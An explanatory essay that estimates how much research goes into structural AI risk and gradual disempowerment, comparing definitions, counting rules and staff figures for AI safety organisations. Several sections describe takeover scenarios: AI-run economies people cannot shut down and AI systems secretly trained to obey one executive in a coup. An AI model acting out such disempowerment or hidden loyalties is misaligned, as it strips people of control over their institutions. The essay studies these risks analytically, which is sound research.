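# How neglected is research on structural AI risk and gradual disempowerment?

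## What are structural AI risk and neglectedness?

Structural AI risk is risk from the way AI changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from a single accident or malicious actor. For example, firms in an industry might each replace staff with AI because their competitors have done so. Many people may then lose their livelihoods, even though the software works and no one means any harm. Neglectedness measures how few resources a problem receives. Philanthropists and people choosing a career consider it alongside a problem's size and difficulty to judge where one more dollar or year of work would do the most good.

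Many writers on structural AI risk call research on it neglected. It should be possible to check this claim by counting the resources the research receives, but both "structural" and "neglected" are imprecise. People disagree about which risks count as structural, and neglect can involve several kinds of resources, some of them hard to measure.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

The idea of structural AI risk comes from two political scientists, Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) criticized the then-common practice in policy circles of sorting AI risks into accidents and misuse. An accident is harm from a system that behaves in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes. Misuse is harm from a person who uses a system for bad ends, such as faking a voice for a phishing attack. Both categories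 are valid, but they direct attention to the most immediate cause of the harm, the faulty machine or the ill-intentioned user, and most of the opportunities to prevent it may lie in earlier causes.

Their best illustration is the railways that European armies depended on before the First World War. The railways ran on interlocking schedules that forced a government to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, this helped turn a crisis full of defensive decisions into a general war. If so, the railways did damage by changing what each government had reason to do, without any malfunction or misuse.

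The structural perspective differs from the misuse and accident perspectives on what would have had to change to prevent a harm. People who think in terms of misuse ask whether the harm would have occurred if the culprit had lacked the motive or the access, and those who think in terms of accidents ask whether it would have occurred if an engineer had been more careful. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations, changing any one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They compared this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

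The influence runs in both directions. In one direction, AI can change the situation in which people act. For instance, nuclear deterrence depends on each side's confidence that enough of its weapons would survive a first strike to hit back. If AI lets a rival track missiles and submarines that used to be safe, even a state with purely defensive aims has a reason to escalate early in a crisis, and any resulting war need not involve AI systems. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also counted monopolistic markets, labour displacement and the erosion of privacy as risks of this kind.

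Existing pressures also shape how people build AI. When an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in early 2018, investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, although commentators had initially blamed its vision software. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and because they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering cutting their unit.

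Dafoe also co-wrote a later, more precise version of this classification. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's approach to preventing severe harm, keeps misuse as it was but divides accidents into misalignment, where the system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and mistakes, where it does harm without knowing. It defines structural risks as harms from interactions between several people, organisations or AI systems that no change to one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would have prevented.

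Shah and colleagues defined structural risks but put them out of scope. They reasoned that each risk tends to need its own remedy, often a new norm or institution that an AI developer is badly placed to supply. This is reasonable for a technical paper, but it means that a long and detailed safety plan from a leading AI company leaves all structural risks for others to address.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, uses yet another term, "systemic risks". It sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and discusses labour markets and human autonomy under the last heading. Going by the table of contents, systemic risks get about 12 pages, malfunctions 13 and malicious use 26. Page counts are a crude measure, but they show that mainstream assessments cover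 the subject, though in less space than misuse.

A deeper problem with counting is that structure is first of all a perspective that can be applied to any risk, as Whittlestone and a co-author stressed in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*. The Uber crash had structural causes and was also, at least in part, an accident, though one commenter objected even to calling it partly an accident, on the grounds that the engineers had chosen looking good over safety. Misinformation from a widely available language model is misuse, yet researchers' incentives to publish may explain why the model was available. If structure is only a perspective, there is no separate set of structural risks, so it makes no sense to ask how much effort "structural risk" should get. Whittlestone and the co-author did allow structural risks to be defined as those in which structural causes are especially important,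 provided one states that definition and accepts a vague border. Any count of the field has to use this kind of definition, with explicit rules for what to include.

### Gradual disempowerment

The best-known structural risk is gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI replaces the people those systems depended on. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a position paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, developed the concept in contrast to the abrupt AI takeovers that writers on AI safety commonly discuss. No AI system in their account has to deceive anyone or seize anything. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile that Cody Fenwick wrote for the careers-advice nonprofit in April 2025, sets out the argument as six claims, in substance these:

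1. Large societal systems, such as economies and governments, roughly serve human interests. They also produce wars and pollution, but on balance people have become more numerous, richer and longer-lived under them.
2. These systems keep serving people because they rely on people's labour and thinking, their votes and their spending.
3. AI weakens that reliance, and a system that relies less on people will serve them less well.
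4. Competition drives adoption all the same. AI systems can outcompete people in key roles, partly because they pursue whatever direction they receive more ruthlessly.
5. Failure in one system spreads to others. Powerful economic actors, for example, have long influenced governments.
6. The loss of human influence may be permanent, and in the extreme case it could lead to extinction.

The argument depends mostly on the second claim. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish explicit controls, such as voting and consumer choice, from an implicit alignment with human preferences that exists only because a system cannot run without human participation. A government that needs its citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers has some reason to keep them healthy and reasonably content, regardless of its constitution. If it no longer needs them, only the explicit controls remain, and Kulveit and colleagues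 expect those to weaken as well.

According to the profile, people would go along with this because adoption looks like success for a long time, and no single decision looks like surrender. For example, a financial firm uses AI trading systems and beats its human competitors, who then buy their own. Politicians with AI advisers win elections. Later, a company board tries to overrule its AI systems and the share price plummets, because the AI had the better strategy. Officials discover that they no longer understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them.

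The fifth claim turns a list of familiar policy problems into a possible catastrophe, and it is harder to establish than the first three. Governments have given in to powerful firms but have also broken them up, so a failure in the economy might as easily prompt the state to correct it as spread to the state. The outcome depends heavily on whether voters still have leverage by then.

A related concern is extreme power concentration, in which a small group uses AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. It overlaps with structural risk because rulers who don't need human workers and soldiers can more easily govern without people's consent. But it also includes deliberate seizures of power, which have an identifiable culprit.

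### The fields next door

Whether a field is small depends on which fields it is compared with. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers or users intend. Misuse research concerns people deliberately using AI to cause harm, such as through weapons or cyberattacks. To classify conference papers, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) defines AI ethics as research on harms to people and groups, such as discrimination, loss of privacy and unaccountable decisions.

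Figures for these fields are rarely cleanly separated. Silva and Oduro used one class, "AI safety", for misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, so a total based on their definition combines technical alignment with misuse and may include some structural work. Ethics and safety research differ more in approach than in subject. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and found that ethics research had long dealt with injustice and tangible harm, while safety research mostly tried to anticipate risks from AI capabilities. Researchers in both fields worried about transparency and inadequate governance. Structural risk overlaps with both because its harms are social, like those studied in ethics, and many of them lie in the future, like those studied in safety.

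Work in one field can also reduce the risks studied in another. Shah and colleagues point out that techniques for aligning models to arbitrary targets would give governments a regulatory tool. Some technical alignment research therefore helps reduce structural risk, though few of the people doing it would describe it that way.

### Scale, solvability and neglectedness

Neglectedness belongs to a framework for comparing problems. According to the topic page on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, Holden Karnofsky developed it around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and is now Coefficient Giving. Owen Cotton-Barratt gave the factors formal definitions in late 2014, and 80,000 Hours adopted them:

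- **Scale** = good done ÷ percentage of the problem solved
- **Solvability** (some authors write "tractability") = percentage of the problem solved ÷ percentage increase in resources
- **Neglectedness** = percentage increase in resources ÷ extra person or dollar

Multiplying the three ratios cancels "percentage of the problem solved" and "percentage increase in resources", because each appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator. The result is the good done per extra person or dollar, which is what a donor or job-seeker wants to know.

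80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* describes the factors as how good it would be to solve a problem, what fraction of it we would expect to solve if the resources for it doubled, and how many resources it already gets.

An example with invented numbers shows how neglectedness works in the formula. Suppose 50 people work on problem A and 1,000 on problem B. Suppose also that fully solving either would do equal good, and that each 1% increase in effort on either would solve 0.1% of it. One more person would increase effort on A by 2% or on B by 0.1%, and so solve 0.2% of A or 0.01% of B. That person would do twenty times as much good working on A, entirely because fewer people already work on it. If it turned out that 950 economists were also working on A under another name, and that their work was just as useful, the advantage would disappear.

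80,000 Hours' *How to make a difference* states that an extra person can have about ten times the impact on a problem that is ten times more neglected, all else equal. The rule assumes diminishing returns, meaning that early workers take the best opportunities and later ones find less to do. It also assumes that few people work on the problem because others have overlooked it, but they may have considered it and left it alone for good reasons.

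80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones, so "combating malaria" will look more pressing than "global health", and a motivated person can raise or lower a problem's score by redefining it. Scale and neglectedness must also refer to the same problem. Someone who measures scale by including every structural harm AI might do, but measures neglectedness by counting only the few people whose papers have "gradual disempowerment" in the title, will get a very high but meaningless score.

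80,000 Hours separates direct effort, by people who consciously work on a problem, from indirect effort, by people who help while doing something else. For example, little money goes directly to research on the causes of ageing, yet most of the progress probably comes from general biomedical research with other aims. Because indirect effort is so hard to measure, 80,000 Hours usually scores only direct effort and adjusts for the indirect kind under solvability, since doubling direct effort will solve less where others have already tried many of the promising approaches. This is consistent as long as someone makes the adjustment, but a low headcount quoted by itself omits it.

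### Money, people and papers

"Resources" in these formulas could mean several things, including money and staff. The 80,000 Hours scoring table treats $10 million a year and 100 full-time staff as the same level of crowding, and $100 million as equal to 1,000 staff, which implies $100,000 per person. Actual costs per person vary between fields. A philosopher on a university salary costs far less than an engineer at an AI company who needs large amounts of computing power, so the gap between structural risk and technical alignment will probably look larger in dollars than in people.

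Funding is also an imperfect measure of neglectedness in other ways. Foundations publish many of their grants, but companies rarely publish what they spend on particular lines of research, and universities fund much scholarship through ordinary salaries, which grant lists omit. A grant announced in one year may also pay for work over the next three years.

Counting people avoids some of this. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE), which counts two people working half time as one. But someone has to estimate the fractions, and the estimate is close to a guess for a political scientist who spends a few weeks a year on AI. A headcount also treats everyone as equally productive, while 80,000 Hours thinks the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. In a field of 50, two or three such people could matter more than any error in the count.

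Papers are easier to count but measure neglectedness less directly, because they record output after a delay and publishing habits vary. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their ethics papers from the proceedings of two conferences. They found no dedicated peer-reviewed conference for safety, and much recent safety work appears as preprints and blog posts, so they added preprints from the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A search limited to journals and conference proceedings would have missed part of the safety field.

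Whichever unit is used, the figure needs a date and should specify whether it covers a single year's effort or all effort to date. 80,000 Hours contrasts malaria nets, which last about two years, with a malaria vaccine, which has to be invented only once. The relevant figure is current spending for nets but all past research for the vaccine. Research on structural risk is more like the vaccine, since an explanation of how institutions come to depend on people remains useful. If so, an annual budget understates the effort because it leaves out decades of older scholarship.

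The number of researchers also depends on which work is included. Paul Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* describes people handing over control to AI systems under competitive pressure, and the profile of gradual disempowerment recommends it as further reading. It appeared in 2019, six years before the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, and a search for "gradual disempowerment" would not find it. Whether a count of 100 researchers is small depends on the size of the field it is compared with.

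The 80,000 Hours profile argues that more people should work on clarifying the problem and perhaps on how to address it, but a copy from April 2026 gives no headcount or budget for existing work. The profile lists four reasons to disagree: advanced AI may help solve the problem by default, the outcome may fall short of an existential catastrophe, there may be no good solutions, and a future without human control might not be so bad. All four concern scale or solvability rather than neglectedness. The profile also names four organisations where a reader might do relevant research, including the group that led the work on the original paper, but it doesn't give the number of people working on the problem at any of them.

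## Which research counts as work on structural risk?

An economist who studies automation and wages may never have heard of gradual disempowerment, but their research may still bear on it, for instance by measuring how much household income depends on work. Including or excluding such researchers can change the estimated size of the field more than any arithmetic error. There are at least five rules for deciding whom to count.

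### Five possible rules

The easiest rule is to count a paper if it uses a term such as "structural risk" or "gradual disempowerment". Anyone can rerun the search and get the same result, but the rule misses people who described the same processes in other words. Kulveit and colleagues cite several, including MacInnes and co-authors, who argued in 2024 that competition between states strongly influences how well those states treat people. In their view, a seemingly beneficial technology can leave people worse off if it makes unequal states more competitive.

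Labels can also mislead. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), which classifies news coverage, "Structure/Power Risks" means the concentration of power and AI resources in a few companies or governments, which is only part of what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure. Critics may also use a label that the original author didn't choose. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) treats the theory in Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) as a gradual disempowerment scenario, but Kasirzadeh's title and abstract use the word "accumulative". A search for "gradual disempowerment" could therefore find the critique but not Kasirzadeh's paper.

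A second rule, based on the mechanism studied, counts research if it helps to confirm or refute one of the six claims in the gradual disempowerment argument. This rule judges work by its substance rather than its vocabulary, but it admits a great deal. For example, Kulveit and colleagues compare a future government funded by AI profits to a rentier state, one that lives on income such as oil revenue and so has less need to please its taxpayers. Research on oil states would therefore count. The rule also leaves out useful work that explains no mechanism, such as a philosopher's argument about whether a future without human control would be bad.

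One could instead classify research by the feared outcome, such as a permanent loss of human influence. This would include most research on sudden AI takeovers, since a successful takeover also disempowers everyone. It would exclude a competition lawyer's work on monopoly in cloud computing if the lawyer has no view on humanity's long-term future. The outcome is also hard to define. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people stay prosperous but direct less and less of the economy, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Someone who counts only papers on absolute disempowerment will exclude many on relative disempowerment.

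Classifying research by its author's purpose corresponds to what 80,000 Hours calls direct effort. This suits headcounts, because people can say what they are trying to do. But it can include research that doesn't help, and it often leaves out useful research done for other reasons. For example, 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says that alignment audits, which check whether someone or something has tampered with an AI system's objectives, can help protect against human power grabs. Many people who develop such audits are mainly worried about misaligned AI. Researchers may also describe their purpose differently to different funders.

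The last rule, based on community, counts everyone who works at an organisation associated with AI safety. Staff lists make this easy to apply, but they include engineers who work on unrelated problems and omit most of the social scientists and historians whom Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted to bring into the subject. Even the gradual disempowerment paper fits the rule badly, because its six authors' affiliations include Charles University in Prague, a British government research agency, a forecasting platform and two Canadian universities.

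### Narrow, middle and broad counts

Since each rule fails in a different way, it is better to count three times:

- The **narrow count** covers only work that names structural risk, gradual disempowerment or AI-driven power concentration as its subject. A passing mention is not enough.
- The **middle count** adds work on an AI-specific mechanism of structural risk that does not use those names.
- The **broad count** adds work in other fields on the same mechanisms when it is not about advanced AI.

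The three counts are nested, so everything in the narrow count is also in the other two. They combine the label and mechanism rules but don't use purpose or community, although published headcounts often do. A funder may apply its own rule.

Much research is only partly about structural risk. A relevance weight is the fraction of a piece of work, a post or a grant that someone judges to bear on structural risk. Ten papers, each with a weight of 0.2, add two papers to the total.

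Six real items show how the counts work. The first is the gradual disempowerment paper. The second is the economist Nicholas Kaldor's 1961 work, which included a roughly constant labour share of national income among the "stylised facts" of economic growth. Kulveit and colleagues use this observation in noting that pay for labour has stayed at around 60% of US GDP for over a century. The third is *AI-Enabled Coups* by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, which 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends for further reading.

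The table's multi-agent safety paper is Critch and Russell's *TASRA* (2023), which classifies large-scale harms from AI and gives particular attention to the interaction of many systems. The fairness audit is Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's 2018 study, which compared the error rates of commercial face-analysis software across skin types and genders. The example for dependence on chatbots is Bengio and colleagues' review of evidence on human autonomy, which covers reliance on AI tools and "AI companion" apps.

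| Item | Narrow | Middle | Broad | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual disempowerment (Kulveit and colleagues) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Names the subject |
| Labour share (Kaldor) | No | No | Yes | Concerns people's economic role, but not AI |
| AI-enabled coups (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Concerns AI-driven power concentration, though by deliberate acts |
| Interacting AI systems (Critch and Russell) | No | In part | In part | Describes a structural mechanism among several other risks |
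| Fairness audit (Buolamwini and Gebru) | No | No | No | Measures unequal errors rather than changes in incentives or power |
| Dependence on chatbots (Bengio and colleagues) | No | In part | In part | Covers the loss of independent judgement, but also loneliness |

Without relevance weights, the narrow count includes two of the six items, the middle count four and the broad count five. A small difference in subject can change which counts include a paper. Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2018 that AI could replace workers across nearly all cognitive tasks, whereas earlier machines replaced them only in narrow tasks. Their paper belongs in the middle count because it concerns AI, while Kaldor's belongs only in the broad count.

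Whether research in the chatbot row counts as work on structural risk depends on what it measures. Bengio and colleagues report early evidence that reliance on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage people to trust outputs with too little scrutiny. This is relevant to whether people can still steer their institutions. They also report that a small share of companion-app users show increased loneliness. That harms those users, but we can infer little about human influence from it alone. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking how common and deep relationships between people and AI become, as one measure of influence over culture, so a study of loneliness could supply useful data without being research on structural risk.

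The fairness row is the most open to dispute. Zwetsloot and Dafoe used accidental algorithmic bias as an example of a problem that one company or country can appropriately tackle alone, but Kasirzadeh cites Buolamwini and Gebru's audit when describing discrimination as one of the social risks that could add up to a catastrophe. The table follows Zwetsloot and Dafoe, because following Kasirzadeh would mean counting much of AI ethics as work on structural risk before asking how far that field studies the same mechanisms.

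### Are deliberate power grabs structural?

Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, wrote the 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration. In *New 80k problem profile*, a post introducing the profile, Hadshar distinguishes gradual disempowerment from two other threats, power grabs and the "intelligence curse". In a power grab, someone deliberately seizes control, for example through a coup by AI-run military forces. The intelligence curse is named after the resource curse, the tendency of some governments rich in oil or minerals to neglect their citizens.

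In both the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment, a government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to look after its citizens. The two differ mainly in who ends up with the power. In the intelligence curse, it goes to the few people who own or control the AI systems, whereas Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which much of it passes to the systems themselves.

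Hadshar called this an opportunistic breakdown based on papers she liked and doubted it was the best one. It still helps with classification, because the intelligence curse and gradual disempowerment meet the usual test for structural risk, while most power grabs don't. For example, if an executive secretly trained military AI systems to appear to serve the state but obey the executive, stopping that one person would prevent the coup.

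The coup isn't necessarily ordinary misuse. Shah and colleagues define misuse as a user instructing an AI system to cause harm against its developer's intent. If the head of an AI company plans the coup, the developer intends the harm. The AI isn't misaligned in their sense either, because it does what its developer wants. A plan organised around misuse and misalignment could miss this case, even though it has an obvious culprit.

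Power grabs also have structural causes. Automation removes the need for human accomplices, who might refuse to help, and military competition may push governments to deploy AI before they can check it for hidden loyalties. Research on why these conditions arise counts as work on structural risk, even if the power grab itself is deliberate. Research on detecting hidden loyalties in a model is closer to technical alignment or security.

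Some scenarios fall between a coup and gradual drift. In one that Hadshar described in an 80,000 Hours interview, elections continue, and voters elect whoever promises them the best material benefits, while a few oligarchs decide foreign policy and investment and shape what people believe. Voters accept this because they are getting richer. The oligarchs want power, but it would be hard to say when they seized it.

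Existing classifications differ on where to put deliberate seizures of power. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh list AI-assisted coups in the same group of safety risks as biochemical weapon design. 80,000 Hours lists extreme power concentration, gradual disempowerment and catastrophic AI misuse as three separate problems. The narrow count includes power concentration because the same researchers often study its deliberate and gradual forms, and grants may not separate the two. Work only on deliberate seizures needs its own tag so that readers who consider it misuse can subtract it. Subtracting it would cut the narrow count in the table above from two items to one.

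### Multi-agent safety and general governance

Multi-agent safety studies what happens when several AI systems interact. Researchers often class it as technical alignment because its remedies include better rules for how agents communicate and bargain. Yet Shah and colleagues define structural risks as those that arise from interactions between several agents, so "multi-agent" is almost part of what "structural" means.

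One of Critch and Russell's examples is the 2010 "flash crash," in which trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped over $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes, before people intervened and reversed the damage. No one firm had intended this harm. To study it, an engineer might look at how the algorithms reacted to one another, and an economist might look at why firms had reason to trade so fast.

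Critch and Russell's fictional "production web" is a clearer case. Companies adopt AI tools that help managers, and the tools soon do most of the managing. Firms that keep people in charge fall behind on price and speed. The automated companies increasingly trade with one another, until materials, construction, freight and energy form a loop that needs no human workers or customers. By the time people realise that the loop no longer serves them, they depend on it for basic needs and cannot safely shut it down. Every step follows from competition, so the story counts as research on structural risk, even though Critch and Russell are computer scientists and wrote it before the term "gradual disempowerment" came into use.

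The middle count therefore includes multi-agent work when the systems belong to different owners and the harm comes from how they compete or interact. It excludes work on making one developer's team of agents cooperate on a task. A paper that covers both gets a relevance weight.

General AI governance research is harder to classify, because almost any rule for AI companies changes their incentives. If changing incentives were enough to qualify, the middle count would include nearly all AI policy research. But Kulveit and colleagues think that misuse and sudden takeover have motivated most work on existential risk from AI, including work on governance. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a similar emphasis. According to CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, the code requires companies to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and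 nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A study of how well companies test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would be governance research, but its subject would be misuse.

Governance research is better classified by the problem a proposal is supposed to solve. The middle count should include research on giving several trusted institutions access to the most powerful models, and on contracts that stop either an AI company or a government from gaining too much control. It should leave out general research on incident reporting, unless that research also examines incentives or power. Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought that the biggest domestic obstacle to structural remedies was usually regulators' lack of resources and competence, so research on building a capable regulator might help with structural risk without mentioning it. Giving such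 research a low relevance weight is probably fairer than leaving it out or counting it in full.

### Systemic, accumulative and societal-scale risks

Several terms sound like synonyms for structural risk but cover different things. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risks" for those that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. This is fairly close to structural risk, but the category changed within a year. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the same heading for a longer list, which *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) summarises as including labour markets, the global divide in AI research, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright. The 2026 list covers only labour markets and human autonomy. Counting "systemic risk" research by the 2026 list instead of the 2025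 one would therefore exclude work on copyright, but also work on market concentration, which is much closer to structural risk.

EU law uses "systemic risk" differently. Article 3 of the AI Act defines it as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread widely along the value chain and have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. Examples in Recital 110, part of the Act's explanatory text, include weapons development, offensive cyber capabilities, loss of control, models that copy themselves, and harmful bias.

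A terrorist who uses a leading model to design a pathogen poses a systemic risk under EU law but a malicious-use risk in the International AI Safety Report. Bengio and colleagues warn of the difference in a footnote, but a keyword search for "systemic risk" would mix the two meanings.

In what Kasirzadeh calls "accumulative" risk, smaller disruptions caused by AI gradually weaken society until a further shock leads to a collapse from which it can't recover. Kasirzadeh contrasts this with "decisive" risk, in which one abrupt event causes the catastrophe. The smaller disruptions can include cyberattacks, disinformation, leaks of private data, discrimination, surveillance and job losses, so misuse and accidents contribute as well as competition.

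Kasirzadeh's scenario also ends differently from the usual account of gradual disempowerment. In hers, fragile systems break down, whereas relative disempowerment could happen in a thriving economy. Research on making institutions resilient to shocks directly addresses the risk of breakdown, but it could worsen disempowerment if the resilient institutions are ones that run well without people.

Critch and Russell use "societal-scale" to describe the size of a harm. They sort such harms by who is accountable, asking whether a single group created the technology and what that group expected or intended. This gives six types: (1) nobody is uniquely responsible; (2) the effect is bigger than the creators expected; (3) the effect is worse than they expected; (4) the creators foresee harm and willfully allow it; (5) criminals use AI as a weapon; and (6) states use AI as a weapon. The first type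 closely matches structural risk, and the fourth may overlap with it when competition rewards indifference. The last two are misuse. Counting all research on societal-scale harms as structural would therefore include much of the work that structural risk research is supposed to be compared with.

### Double counting and disagreement

Some technical alignment work also reduces structural risk, so one project can belong to both fields even when the definitions are clear. For example, a $1 million project might develop an audit that can detect both misaligned goals and secret loyalties. Counting the full $1 million toward each field would make their combined funding appear to be $2 million.

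One solution is to allow each item a single category. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) prompts a language model to put each item into one of seven risk areas "without overlap". This makes the totals add up, but an item that belongs in two areas is counted in only one. Gradual disempowerment would have to go under either "Human-computer interaction" or "Socioeconomic & Environmental Harms". The seven areas come from *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of published AI risks. An early version of its classification put delegating essential decisions to AI, and the resulting loss of skills and autonomy, under human-computer interaction, so someone who looked only at the socioeconomic category would miss it.

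The alternative is to allow overlapping tags, and the better choice depends on the question. Splitting the audit's $1 million, perhaps half and half, is better for comparing how a fixed sum is divided between fields. But splitting can understate the effort when the question is how neglected structural risk is, because an audit that also finds misaligned goals is no worse at finding secret loyalties. The full $1 million may then count towards each problem, provided nobody adds the totals together.

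A count should include a measure of agreement between coders, because even careful coders can disagree. In a later comment, Whittlestone's co-author on the post about structural risk considered calling harms accidents if they came mostly from incompetence, misuse if mostly from malice, and structural if mostly from incentives, but acknowledged that nobody knows exactly what "mostly" means. Another commenter preferred the finer distinctions that lawyers draw, which run from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accidents. That scale helps separate misuse from accidents, but it grades one person's state of mind, and structural risk arises where changing any one person would make little difference.

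Published sources also differ on how to classify biased outputs, so a coder can defend either classification. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* lists them under malfunctions, but under Kasirzadeh's account they may count as part of a slow-moving catastrophe.

Coders can also disagree about relevance weights. One might give Critch and Russell's paper a weight of one-sixth, because one of its six types closely matches structural risk. Another might give it more, because that type comes with two detailed stories. The difference is trivial for a single paper, but 1,000 economics papers would add 100 papers to the broad count at a weight of 0.1 and 300 at a weight of 0.3.

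## How many people work on structural risk?

Nobody seems to have published a headcount for structural risk as a whole. The closest is a 2025 count of staff at each AI safety organisation, from which readers can add up the staff at those that study structural risk. Two people who work on extreme power concentration have also guessed the size of their own field. These sources suggest that between a dozen and a few dozen people work on structural risk, in a wider AI safety field of more than a thousand.

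### The AI safety field in 2025

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) estimated that about 600 FTEs were working on technical AI safety and about 500 on non-technical AI safety, which includes policy, governance and advocacy. McAleese's earlier estimates for 2022 were about 300 and 100.

He searched the web for organisations with help from Gemini Deep Research, a Google tool that browses websites and writes up what it finds. His figure for each organisation is what he calls "an intuitive guess", based on its staff page, LinkedIn profiles and published work. For organisations that also do other work, he guessed what fraction of the staff worked on safety.

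The 2025 totals are more trustworthy than the estimated growth since 2022. The estimate for technical FTEs rose from 300 to 600 in three years, or 26% a year, which is close to the 21% trend that McAleese fitted to the technical data. The estimate for non-technical FTEs rose from 100 to 500, or 71% a year, but the fitted trend is only about 30%. Some of the apparent growth probably comes from a longer list of organisations rather than new staff.

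The trend lines overstate early staffing because they assume that every organisation had its 2025 staff from its first day, which credits Google DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010. One commenter who was around in 2015 remembered at most 30 people in the whole field that year, compared with about 50 in the model, and McAleese agreed that his figure was too high. Still, the field has clearly grown. In 2022 McAleese found 45 researchers on Google Scholar who listed AI governance as an interest, and by 2025 there were over 300.

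The post sorts technical organisations by research area. Its rows add up to 122 FTEs for interpretability, which tries to explain what happens inside AI models, and 100 for evaluations, which test what models can do and how they behave. It has no category for structural risk or misuse. One reader asked whether the count covered only misalignment or also included misuse and gradual disempowerment. The reply mentioned misalignment and misuse but not gradual disempowerment.

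### Picking out the structural organisations

Six rows in the tables look most relevant. Three are organisations that explicitly study gradual disempowerment or power concentration, so they belong in the narrow count. The other three work on related mechanisms or remedies and fit better in the middle count.

| Organisation | FTEs | Category in the post | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought | 8 | Research | Narrow |
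| ACS | 5 | Interdisciplinary | Narrow |
| Formation Research | 2 | Lock-in risk research | Narrow |
| AI Objectives Institute | 16 | Research | Middle |
| Vincent Conitzer's group | 8 | Multi-agent alignment | Middle |
| Softmax | 3 | Multi-agent alignment | Middle |

The three narrow organisations have 15 FTEs in total. The post's corrected totals are 604 technical and 500 non-technical FTEs, or 1,104 together, so the narrow organisations account for 1.4%. All six organisations together have 42 FTEs, or 3.8%. For each person at the three narrow organisations, about 40 people work on technical safety, including about eight on interpretability.

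Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), a research group in Prague, led the work on the gradual disempowerment paper. Forethought, a research nonprofit, studies macrostrategy, or how the whole transition to advanced AI might go. Formation Research studies lock-in, the risk that some group or set of values becomes permanently entrenched, and has published a survey of power concentration.

Fifteen is probably too high for these three organisations, because not everyone there works full-time on structural risk. Forethought, for example, also writes about how quickly AI might improve itself. Counting Forethought and ACS at half weight would cut the total from 15 to 8.5. The table also dates Forethought to 2018, when it was a foundation supporting academic research on global priorities, so the row doesn't show how recent its AI work is.

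But 15 is too low for the field, because people elsewhere also work on structural risk. "Gradual Disempowerment" was co-written by David Krueger, who appears in the table with a group of 15 under reinforcement-learning safety. Another co-author is affiliated with ARIA, a British government research agency, which has a single FTE under "provably safe AI". A third, David Duvenaud at the University of Toronto, has no row. A count that puts each organisation under one heading will miss people like this, and many of those who write about structural risk do so alongside another job.

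The AI Objectives Institute accounts for 16 of the 42 FTEs in the larger figure. The institute is known for software that helps large groups deliberate and summarises what they think. This may help people keep control of their institutions, and 80,000 Hours lists tools for reasoning and coordination among the ways to resist power concentration. But someone who considers this software general civic technology could reasonably leave the institute out, which would reduce the total to 26 FTEs, or 2.4%.

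One could just as reasonably add organisations. The AI Now Institute, with 15 FTEs, has written for years about the power of large technology companies. Including all of it would raise the total from 42 to 57 FTEs and the share to 5.2%. Governance organisations in general, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has 40 FTEs, are a bigger source of uncertainty. If a tenth of the work at every non-technical organisation outside the table above bears on structural risk, that would add about 48 FTEs, more than the current total for all six organisations, and bring the share to about 8%. A tenth is only an illustration, but the estimate depends heavily on this fraction, which nobody has assessed systematically.

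### How far to trust the data

The first version of the post listed Apart Research, which runs research hackathons, twice, at 10 and 40 FTEs. After a reader pointed this out, McAleese replaced the two rows with a single row of 30. He also added a few non-technical organisations, so the total only fell from 1,109 to 1,104 and the percentages hardly changed. But correcting this one organisation's count removed 20 FTEs, more than the whole narrow total of 15.

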